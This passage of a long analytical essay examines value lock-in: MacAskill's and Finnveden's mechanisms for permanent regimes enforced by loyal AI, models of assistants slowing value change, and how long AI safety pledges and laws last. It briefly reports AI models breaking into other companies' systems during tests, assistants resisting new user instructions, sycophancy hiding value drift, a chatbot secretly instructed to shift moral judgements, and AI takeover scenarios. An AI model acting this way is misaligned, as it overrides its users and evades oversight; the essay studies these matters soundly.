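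Under Schwitzgebel's more favourable assumptions, a lock-in would have a 1 per cent chance of ending in each million years, and so only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. But the average lock-in would still last 100 million years, and half would last longer than 69 million. A new lock-in would have a 99.999 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Suppose one set of locked-in values would be better than another by a billion QALYs a year, about a sixth of what Tarsney thinks civilisation now produces. Over 100 million years, the difference comes to 10^17 QALYs, or 10^15 after allowing for Schwitzgebel's 1 per cent chance that lock-in happens at all. A $1 million grant would then match Tarsney's public-health benchmark of 10,000 QALYs if, in a world where lock-in happens, it had one chance in a hundred billion of bringing about the better values. Whether any grant made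 today has even that chance depends on whether its effects last until lock-in.

Schwitzgebel also objects that a very rigid system of government might raise existential risk because it couldn't respond to unforeseen problems. An institution could keep its goals fixed for millions of years while inventing new defences. However, the most reliable way to prevent drift is to stop learning, which would leave the institution with only the defences it already had. Its founders would have to accept some risk of drift or some risk of being unprepared. A hazard rate of 1 per cent per million years may therefore be too low, whether or not the institution keeps learning.

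### What Finnveden and colleagues do not claim

They argue that very stable institutions will be feasible, but say much less about whether anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution whose goals they couldn't revise if they changed their minds.

They also allow that most people might reach similar conclusions about what is good after enough reflection. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, every institution that takes philosophy seriously might end up with the same values. Efforts to influence those values would then be redundant, however stable the institutions were. The original choice of values would make a lasting difference only to institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

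They expect some form of lock-in partly on statistical grounds. If the world has even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years and a 99.995 per cent chance within ten thousand. But a lock-in nine thousand years from now would do little to preserve the effects of what people do today, since nearly all of those effects would have washed out by then.

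### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen within the lifetimes of people now alive. He accepts that civilisation has always changed, but thinks it could still settle into a lasting state. The table shows his mechanisms for lock-in alongside the causes of past instability that Finnveden and colleagues list.

| What has ended or changed past regimes | Example | What could remove it |
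|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
| Death and new generations | Changes of leader altered Soviet ideology | Rulers stop ageing, or design successors who share their values |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, the point at which no major inventions remain |
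| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and police |

Immortality might prolong dictatorships less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. MacAskill's example avoids some of these. He imagines that Stalin had copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness.

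Designing successors would be a more reliable method. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could design his subjects to sincerely approve of him would not need to spy on them. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a generation with different views replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who made sure that their children shared their moral views would unintentionally end that progress.

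Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could bind future generations like this if those generations had the creativity and intelligence that philosophers value. He may be right, but people who design their successors could leave those qualities out, or allow creativity everywhere except in politics and ethics. His objection is therefore strongest against the lock-ins that people have most reason to want. A society that forbade open debate might keep its founders' opinions much longer than one that prized it.

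As a compromise, Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except the kinds its founders endorse, such as those made through voting or moral reflection. This would preserve the procedure for making changes while leaving most of the results open.

People might also make their own beliefs and desires permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who uses future technology to ensure that no evidence could ever change his faith. Someone who chose to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would not want to reverse the decision. This would affect the long run only if such people held power for a very long time.

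Technological maturity and a dominant world power would both remove sources of upheaval. A global dictator could still give up power or change his mind, but he would never have to defend his views. MacAskill fears that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are especially likely to reach that position.

If no single power came to dominate, strong defence could preserve a division of power among several. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give defenders a permanent advantage. In that case, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it indefinitely, and it would matter a great deal whether governments allocated the stars by auction, by agreement or to the first arrival. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every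 star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

### How a short hold on power could become a long one

None of these technologies has to be ready when the process begins. Suppose a new world government is very likely to stay in power for ten years. In that time its leaders find a way to secure the next twenty, and during those twenty they secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a ruler could pay for a few decades of stability first and more later.

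A regime can have a good chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough over time. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, its chance of surviving a million years is 0.9^100,000, or practically zero. If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, 17 stages cover more than a million years, and the regime has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk also halves from one stage to the next, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

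Escape velocity therefore depends on a hazard rate that keeps falling. Past rulers also used each decade in power to prepare for the next, but their hazard rates didn't fall for long, because they aged, their allies deserted them and foreign armies invaded. MacAskill claims that technology could remove these obstacles one by one, and that a regime might only have to survive until they were gone. Given how soon AGI may arrive, he thinks it likely that somebody could already start this process.

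He suggests that the US Founding Fathers may have steered the long-run future without knowing it. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form and gained influence for more than two hundred years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on liberal ideas, the founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have preferred.

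MacAskill offers this only as a possibility. It also requires that, without the US Constitution, a country with different values would have won the AI race. If another liberal country would have led instead, the founders' long-run influence might be slight. The US Constitution's survival is also a misleading guide here, since people remember it partly because so many other constitutions failed.

The original Constitution also protected slavery. If copies of the founders' minds had interpreted it from the start, and loyal machines had enforced their rulings, the amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 might never have passed. The founders' liberal values are worth preserving today partly because later Americans could change the rest.

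### A third of the uncertainty this century

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500, and a fall of a third would leave about 1,670.

Very different events could produce that fall. This century might have a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two in three chance of settling nothing. Or it might be certain to move the probability of the good outcome from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent, which wouldn't require an eternal dictator or an unchangeable constitution. The estimate therefore measures how much this century will settle, and it doesn't imply a one in three chance of permanent tyranny.

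The argument rests partly on speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, while human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. They calculate that if the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In such a period, a small lead in AI could make one country or alliance dominant, and leaders would have strong reasons to secure their power quickly, if only to survive the upheaval. MacAskill also cites forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100.

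These considerations support a substantial fall in variance, but they don't establish that it would be a third. Someone could accept the forecasts and still expect a fall of only a tenth if they thought rival powers would keep one another in check or the first AI institutions would soon break down. MacAskill presents the one-third figure as his own view, and it is best treated as an informed guess.

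He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This challenges the view that extinction is the only event whose effects don't wash out. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he gives better than even odds that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Together these estimates imply a less than 25 per cent chance that the region stays empty, so preventing extinction would mostly change who lives there.

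An AI takeover probably wouldn't leave the region empty either, since the AI systems would build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the long-run future must therefore already believe that people can predict, at least roughly, which of two inhabited futures would be better.

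## How AI systems may already slow changes in people's values

Two groups of researchers have modelled a process in which chatbots slow changes in people's values. People ask chatbots for advice, the chatbots have learned what those people used to think, and old opinions outlast the conditions that produced them. Unlike the institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe, this process doesn't need loyal AI or enough power to defeat every rival.

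### An assistant that remembers

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model represents a user's values as a list of numbers, *V*, and the assistant's estimate of those values as *M*. The environment, *E*, is the set of values that would serve the user best under current conditions.

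At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user's present values:

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ) *M*(*t*) + λ *V*(*t*).

The user learns from experience, which draws her towards *E*, while the assistant draws her back towards its estimate:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + α[*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)] + *w*[*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)].

The full version adds small random changes and a pull towards the values of the user's friends. α measures how much the assistant influences its user. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", but admit that this isn't the standard use of the term. Their default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05.

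Suppose an engineer at the laboratory that adopted the incident-reporting standard starts with an attitude to reporting of 0, on a scale from 0 (she reports only when forced) to 1 (she reports as a matter of course). The standard moves the attitude that would serve her best from 0 to 1. After one step, experience has moved her to 0.05, but her AI assistant's estimate of her attitude is still 0. When she asks for help with a message about a fault, it drafts the sort of brush-off she used to write. In the next step, experience moves her forward by 0.0475 and the assistant pulls her back by 0.005, so she reaches 0.0925 instead of 0.0975. The pull grows for about ten steps, then fades as the assistant's estimate catches up with her attitude.

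The user may not notice this. In the model, people use an assistant less when its estimate of their values differs from their actual values, but not when both are out of date together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, makes the trap worse by hiding that difference.

### Falling behind a moving target

If the environment moves at a constant speed *v*, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance. The assistant's estimate trails her by *v*/λ, so it holds her back by α*v*/λ at every step. Experience has to make up for this as well as keep her moving at speed *v*, and it can do so only if her distance from the environment is

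(α + λ)*v* / (λ*w*).

At the default settings, this puts her 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant. The distance increases with α whatever the other settings are, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that no fixed amount of influence avoids this drawback.

With a constant delay, the engineer's values still change as fast as her surroundings do, only later, so the delay is not lock-in. Change does slow down in a version of the model where institutions adjust, at a rate κ, to what people already value. The speed of change is then *v* divided by 1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ). If κ is 0.05, society changes at half of *v*, the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, and at a third of *v* once everyone has an assistant.

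### Recovery after a shock

To test sudden changes, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 60 values each, abruptly moved the environment by 0.8 units, and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Utility measures how well values fit conditions. Recovery took longer when the assistants' influence was stronger, and far longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a smaller experiment, they applied a shock of 1.5 units at step 30. The population with α at 0.1 soon recovered, but the one with α at 0.5, which they describe as trapped, was still badly adapted when the run ended at step 150.

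Their own mathematics suggests that it was only slow. They prove that if the environment stays put after the shock and every setting is above zero, all disturbances die away exponentially. Ignoring social influence, the rates of decay come from the equation

*s*² + (α + λ + *w*)*s* + λ*w* = 0.

At the default settings, the slower of the two rates is about 2.2 per cent a step, so the long-run half-life of a disturbance is about 32 steps, compared with 14 without an assistant. At α = 0.5, the half-life is about 89 steps. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, when about 37 per cent of the gap would have remained. In a longer run, the gap would have kept closing.

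These half-lives are calculated from Tomašev and colleagues' model, but they don't report them. The calculation leaves out social influence. This should make little difference, since they show that friends' influence on one another doesn't alter the path of the average when everyone faces the same environment. The table extends the calculation to assistants that learn more slowly, with α and *w* at their defaults.

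| Assistant | Long-run half-life in steps | Share of the gap left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Practically nothing |
| λ = 0.1 | 32 | Less than a billionth |
| λ = 0.01 | 217 | 3% |
| λ = 0.001 | About 2,090 | 48% |
| λ = 0 (never updates) | None, because the gap stops closing | 67% |

Only the frozen assistant in the last row makes the influence of the user's old values permanent. Her values settle at a weighted average of the old ones and the ones that now suit her, with a weight of α/(α + *w*), or two-thirds, on the old. The engineer would stop at 0.33. If λ were 0.001, she would eventually reach 1, but after 50 steps the two cases would differ by less than one percentage point, so a short study could easily mistake very slow decay for lock-in.

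The paper doesn't specify how long a step is. If a step is a month, the default assistant lengthens the half-life of a shock from just over one year to between two and three years. If a step is a year, almost nothing of a shock today would remain in the year 3000.

Even the frozen assistant may not preserve values for long in the real world, because real users die and the simulated ones never do. Tomašev and colleagues say their results apply only within a generation. An engineer's assistant could keep her at 0.33 for life, but the engineer who replaced her would start with a new assistant.

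A developer's principles could outlast individual users. In another extension, each assistant's estimate is also drawn towards a fixed list of values chosen by its developer. If this pull is as strong as the default learning rate, users settle halfway between the developer's values and those that suit their circumstances. The developer could give every new generation the same list, but it could also rewrite the list, as Anthropic did when it issued a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The hazard rate here therefore depends mostly on how often developers rewrite their lists.

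### What happens to a new influence

A shock to the environment tests how long old values survive. The researcher who wrote the standard instead wants to know whether her influence on people's values now will last longer because of AI.

Suppose a training course raises the engineer's attitude by one unit, but nothing in her surroundings supports the change. Without an assistant, half the gain disappears in 14 steps. With the default assistant, half disappears in about 6, because the assistant remembers her as she was before the course. But the assistant also learns a little of the new attitude, so after about 35 steps more of the gain remains than without it. Summed over all later steps, the gain is 20 units either way, but the assistant spreads it over a longer period. If the assistant had fully learned the new attitude before the course's influence ended, the total would have been 40.

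The result is different when institutions adjust to people's values, because no independent standard then draws those values back. A change in values never fades completely, much as a small improvement in safety culture would never fade in expectation if culture followed a random walk. With κ at 0.05, raising everybody's values by one unit leaves them permanently half a unit higher without assistants and a third of a unit higher with them. If the assistants have already learned the higher values, the permanent rise is two-thirds of a unit. Assistants reinforce the values people held when the assistants learned them, which helps an established norm and hinders a new one.

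Whether this slowing is harmful depends on the norm. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that *E* is the right direction of change, but they acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people if, for instance, support for human rights were eroding. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that relaxes its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind. The assistant would have to determine which values suit current conditions, and people often disagree about this.

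### Counting the same opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop between one language model and many people. Everyone estimates the same unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the model what she believes. The model combines these beliefs and shares the result, which she treats as new evidence even though her own opinion is part of it. She becomes more confident and reports this to the model, whose next answer reflects her increased confidence.

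With *N* participants including the model, let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. (These are unrelated to the learning rate λ.) A unit of confidence that travels from one person to the model, and from there to all *N* − 1 people, comes back as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

Up to this value, everyone eventually learns the truth from new measurements. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while evidence still arrives at a steady rate, so the shared belief stops changing. With 100 people and one model, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

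Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then locks in a false belief, but only in the weak sense that its final estimate has zero probability of being exactly right. The same is true of almost any estimate that stops improving. For example, if 100 people each made one measurement with a typical error of 10 units, and their average was then never updated, it would typically be wrong by about 1 unit.

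Having many users doesn't automatically push the loop over the threshold, either. If the model averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the model more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

The lock-in also depends on continued trust. If a scandal reduced the product to 0.81, inherited confidence would shrink by 19 per cent on each round trip. After about 66 round trips, a belief with the weight of a million measurements would have the weight of one, and new evidence could shift it again. So in this model, the relevant hazard rate is the chance that people stop relying on the chatbot.

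Better training might weaken the loop too. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop, this training cut drift and related errors by 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and by 79 to 91 per cent in another. The simulation ran for only three rounds and used a formula to set how often the simulated people repeated what the model told them.

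### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They used the same model to simulate an authority that could see the group's opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale.

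The instructions made this kind of outcome likely, because they described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, barred them from calling the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside. Real people might behave differently from copies of one model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included humans kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

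Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their version contains about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main measure covers only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

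They then looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4, but on the main measure it rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5. After one GPT-3.5 update, a different measure also pointed to a rise, though the result was just short of statistical significance. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

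A fall in the variety of concepts people mention after an update doesn't establish that a feedback loop caused it. The new version might answer differently or attract different tasks, even if its training used nothing from earlier conversations. The concepts people mention are also a poor guide to what they value. Someone who spends a month asking about a single abortion law is covering fewer topics, but her views may not have changed.

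Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, find that it contains far too many expert users and many automated requests, though Qiu's team removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. These users' habits barely changed, while the user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Similar turnover among WildChat's users could produce a trend in diversity without anyone's ideas becoming narrower. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and want randomised experiments with human subjects.

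### Do real assistants hold people back?

Nobody has measured α, λ or *w* for actual users, but some experiments are relevant to the assumptions behind them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports that an assistant's history with a user can lead it to resist a new instruction or alter the work it was asked to do. This resembles an estimate *M* that lags behind *V*. A follow-up experiment with 360 people used replies the researchers had written in advance, so it can't show how often real assistants behave this way.

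People may not update as smoothly as the equations assume, either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) re-analyses 7,200 trials with 240 people and finds that their stated beliefs often didn't change after feedback. Some of this may be because participants used the slider coarsely. But if people do ignore small discrepancies, a weak pull from an assistant could have no effect, and a small change in conditions could leave their values unchanged even without AI.

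Chatbots can also change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 at the follow-up. Ratings didn't change significantly after conversations on neutral subjects.

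The chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless a rating was already at the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues say that further checks rule this out as the explanation. If they are right, a short conversation can shift a moral judgement in whichever direction the chatbot's instructions specify. Their follow-up ended after 16 days, which is too soon to tell whether such a shift has a half-life of months or decades.

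## Which present effects would last until lock-in

Lock-in preserves only what is in place when it happens, so a present effect must last until then to be preserved. For example, if a world government fixed people's values in 2040, it would fix the values they held that year, and a change of mind that had worn off by 2030 would not be preserved.

### What lock-in would keep and what it would erase

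Even if the laboratory still follows the researcher's incident-reporting standard when lock-in begins, the standard could disappear, because a different company might build the AI systems that go on to run the world's institutions. If ten companies are equally likely to build those systems, and only this laboratory uses the standard, there is a nine in ten chance that the systems will come from a company that doesn't use it.

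Even a norm that every company shares could disappear if the winners dislike it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that Pope Innocent III set out to eradicate. The crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. In Tarsney's terms, the crusade was a nullifying event. Lock-in under hostile rulers would be another, and it could cancel thousands of separate diffuse effects at once.

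Lock-in might also leave the relevant feature open. MacAskill suggests that a group could secure its power first and fix particular laws only later, so a regime might rule permanently and still rewrite its safety rules every year. Reporting standards are especially likely to stay open because they are tools, and an institution with permanent goals would replace its tools whenever it found better ones. The attitude behind the standards, that whoever runs a powerful system must tell others when it fails, is more likely to be locked in. MacAskill thinks that countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely, and such a treaty could include a duty to disclose failures.

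A society that kept reflecting on its values might drop that duty after a few centuries, or might have adopted it without the researcher. Either way, she would have made no difference to the long-run future.

As with extinction, the standard could also matter even if it didn't last. A single report could keep a disloyal model out of power and so change which lock-in happened. The researcher has to estimate the chance of this separately from the chance that the standard persists.

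### Multiplying the conditions

Let *L* be the probability that lock-in happens, *T* the number of years until it does, and *h* the hazard rate of the effect in the meantime. Let *F* be the chance that lock-in fixes the relevant feature in the form the effect gave it, and *N* the share of the effect that isn't redundant. The expected share of the effect that lock-in preserves is then

*L* × e^(-*hT*) × *F* × *N*.

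Each factor is conditional on the earlier conditions holding, so *F* is the chance that the feature becomes fixed if lock-in happens and the effect has survived until then.

AI companies often rewrite their policies, so the hazard rate used here for the standard is 10 per cent a year, twice the rate assumed so far. At that rate, the standard has a 61 per cent chance of surviving until lock-in if lock-in comes in 5 years, and an 8 per cent chance if it comes in 25. The other factors are guesses. With *L* at 20 per cent, *F* at 5 per cent and *N* at 10 per cent, the product is about 6 in 10,000 if lock-in comes in 5 years and 8 in 100,000 if it comes in 25.

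If lock-in comes soon, decay reduces the product least of the four factors. Halving the hazard rate would then raise the product by only 28 per cent, whereas choosing a subject that nobody else would have worked on could raise it tenfold. If lock-in is 25 years away, halving the hazard rate would multiply the product by 3.5.

*N* may also shrink as the time until lock-in grows. If the laboratory would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance each year of adopting an equivalent standard, the chance that it would still have lacked one is 1 in 32 after five years and about 1 in 34 million after 25. Treating *N* as constant is reasonable only for the part of an effect that nobody else would ever have produced.

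Nobody knows *T*, so the researcher should average the survival probability over the possible waits, as she would over hazard rates. If she thinks waits of 5 and 25 years are equally likely, the standard has a 34 per cent chance of surviving until lock-in, compared with 22 per cent for a wait of exactly 15 years. Nearly nine-tenths of the 34 per cent comes from the 5-year wait, so her influence through persistence depends mostly on lock-in coming early.

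### How long the wait might be

Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. A former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher alleges that AI companies are building something that could threaten human existence by the end of the decade (CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, 2026). As of July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. The older Metaculus forecasts that MacAskill cites leave a 23 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2045 or not at all. If lock-in came at the same time as AGI, the standard would have about a 55 per cent chance of lasting until lock-in if AGI arrived in October 2032, and a 15 per cent chance if it arrived at the end of 2045.

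But AGI and lock-in are different events, and people might take decades after AGI to build a permanent institution, or might never build one. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2032 and lock-in followed twenty years later, the standard's chance of surviving would be only about 7 per cent. Lock-in could also come sooner than the forecasts suggest, because a regime might reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity before AGI arrived.

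The hazard rate might not stay at 10 per cent either, if AGI speeds up technological change as much as MacAskill expects. Suppose AGI arrives in five years, lock-in follows five years later, and each year between AGI and lock-in brings as much upheaval as ten ordinary years. The standard's chance of surviving the decade then falls from 37 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A workplace norm could be more likely to be abandoned in the few years after AGI than in all the years before it.

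A short wait also has a disadvantage, because it leaves an effect less time to spread. Suppose one more laboratory copies the standard each year, and each laboratory using it has a 10 per cent hazard rate of dropping it. The expected number of laboratories using it after *T* years is 10 − 9e^(-0.1*T*). This is about 4.5 after five years and 9.3 after 25, even though the original laboratory will probably have dropped the standard by then. Whether a longer wait helps or hurts depends on whether the effect spreads faster than it disappears.

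### Pledges and laws since 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, two years and five months later.

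Anthropic's promise to pause had already weakened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise required little sacrifice while Anthropic could meet its own requirements, so those years were a weak test of how long the promise would last.

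Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly. These problems are likely to get worse as models become more capable. If so, a demanding pledge becomes more likely to be abandoned in any given year as lock-in approaches.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, however, and by then 11 other companies had adopted similar policies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause after it had dropped the written commitment. But this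 may have been less because of the 2023 promise than because AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests that year.

When one company drops a pledge, other pledges may become less secure. Williams and Freund fear that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outside observers now consider all such commitments worthless.

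The short record of AI statutes isn't encouraging, though statutes ought to be more durable because repealing one takes a vote. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law that the privacy group EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado replaced the original before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

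In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. On 27 March 2026, she signed a substantially different version (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so legislators weakened it before any company had to obey it.

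Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers will have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. This is part of what the researcher wants. But the law's definition covers only grave events, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, so an AI agent deleting a customer's files would not normally count.

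Congress could override all of these laws at once. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. A House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Illinois's law allows a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule instead. A federal law could then supersede the Illinois reporting duty without ending the reporting itself, which is what matters to the researcher.

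Even a temporary override of state AI laws could have permanent effects if lock-in came before the laws returned. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, who objected to a proposed three-year override because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

### Methods, people and written principles

Some technical methods have lasted longer than the commitments that led to them. To meet its policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, filters that check users' requests and a model's answers for help with weapons. It has used them since May 2025, and some other companies have built similar ones. In October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around these filters, almost three months ahead of the target described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That target was one of the non-binding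 goals introduced by the policy that dropped the pause commitment.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has lasted longer. Researchers concerned about AI risk helped develop the modern version in 2017, and companies still use forms of it.

Unlike documents, people can carry an idea from one employer to another and adapt it when the technology changes. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he helped to found the company. Most people who train in AI safety in their twenties could still be working in 25 years, but they might lose their influence before lock-in if AI systems took over their research. Some will also change their minds or leave the field, and they are easier to overlook than those who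 went on to run a company.

If AI systems one day enforce permanent institutions, their trained values are among the features most likely to be fixed, so *F* is higher for the written principles used to train them than for an office procedure. The survival of these principles is less certain. A principle in Claude's constitution of January 2026 would last until lock-in only if every later edition kept it and every new model learned it.

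The table shows how likely each of these carriers would have been to last as long as it has at two different hazard rates.

| Carrier | Record up to December 2026 | Chance at 10% a year | Chance at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Dropped after 2.4 years | 78% | 98% |
| California's AI safety law | In force for 11 months | 91% | 99% |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | In use for 19 months | 85% | 98% |
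| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | In use for about 9 years | 41% | 91% |
| Amodei's work on AI risk | 10 years | 37% | 90% |
| Claude's current constitution | In use for 11 months | 91% | 99% |

Even the ten-year record is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower rate, and it is in the table partly because it lasted. The broken promise is no more informative, since a single pledge that ended after 2.4 years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any hazard rate from about 1 per cent a year to one so high that pledges last eight months on average. Someone would have to watch 300 independent laws for a year without seeing one fail to rule out a rate above 1 per cent a year with the same confidence. State AI laws aren't independent, because legislators copy one another and a single act of Congress could override them all.

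### Would the same things have happened anyway?

An effect that lasts until lock-in may still be one that would have happened anyway. A sceptic can argue that AI would have developed in much the same way without the AI safety movement. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) made dangerous AI a familiar idea decades ago. Companies want to understand their models and make them reliable because customers won't pay for a system that misbehaves. Legislators had other reasons to act, such as deepfakes and threats to jobs. US states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the trade group CCIA cited in Broadband Breakfast.

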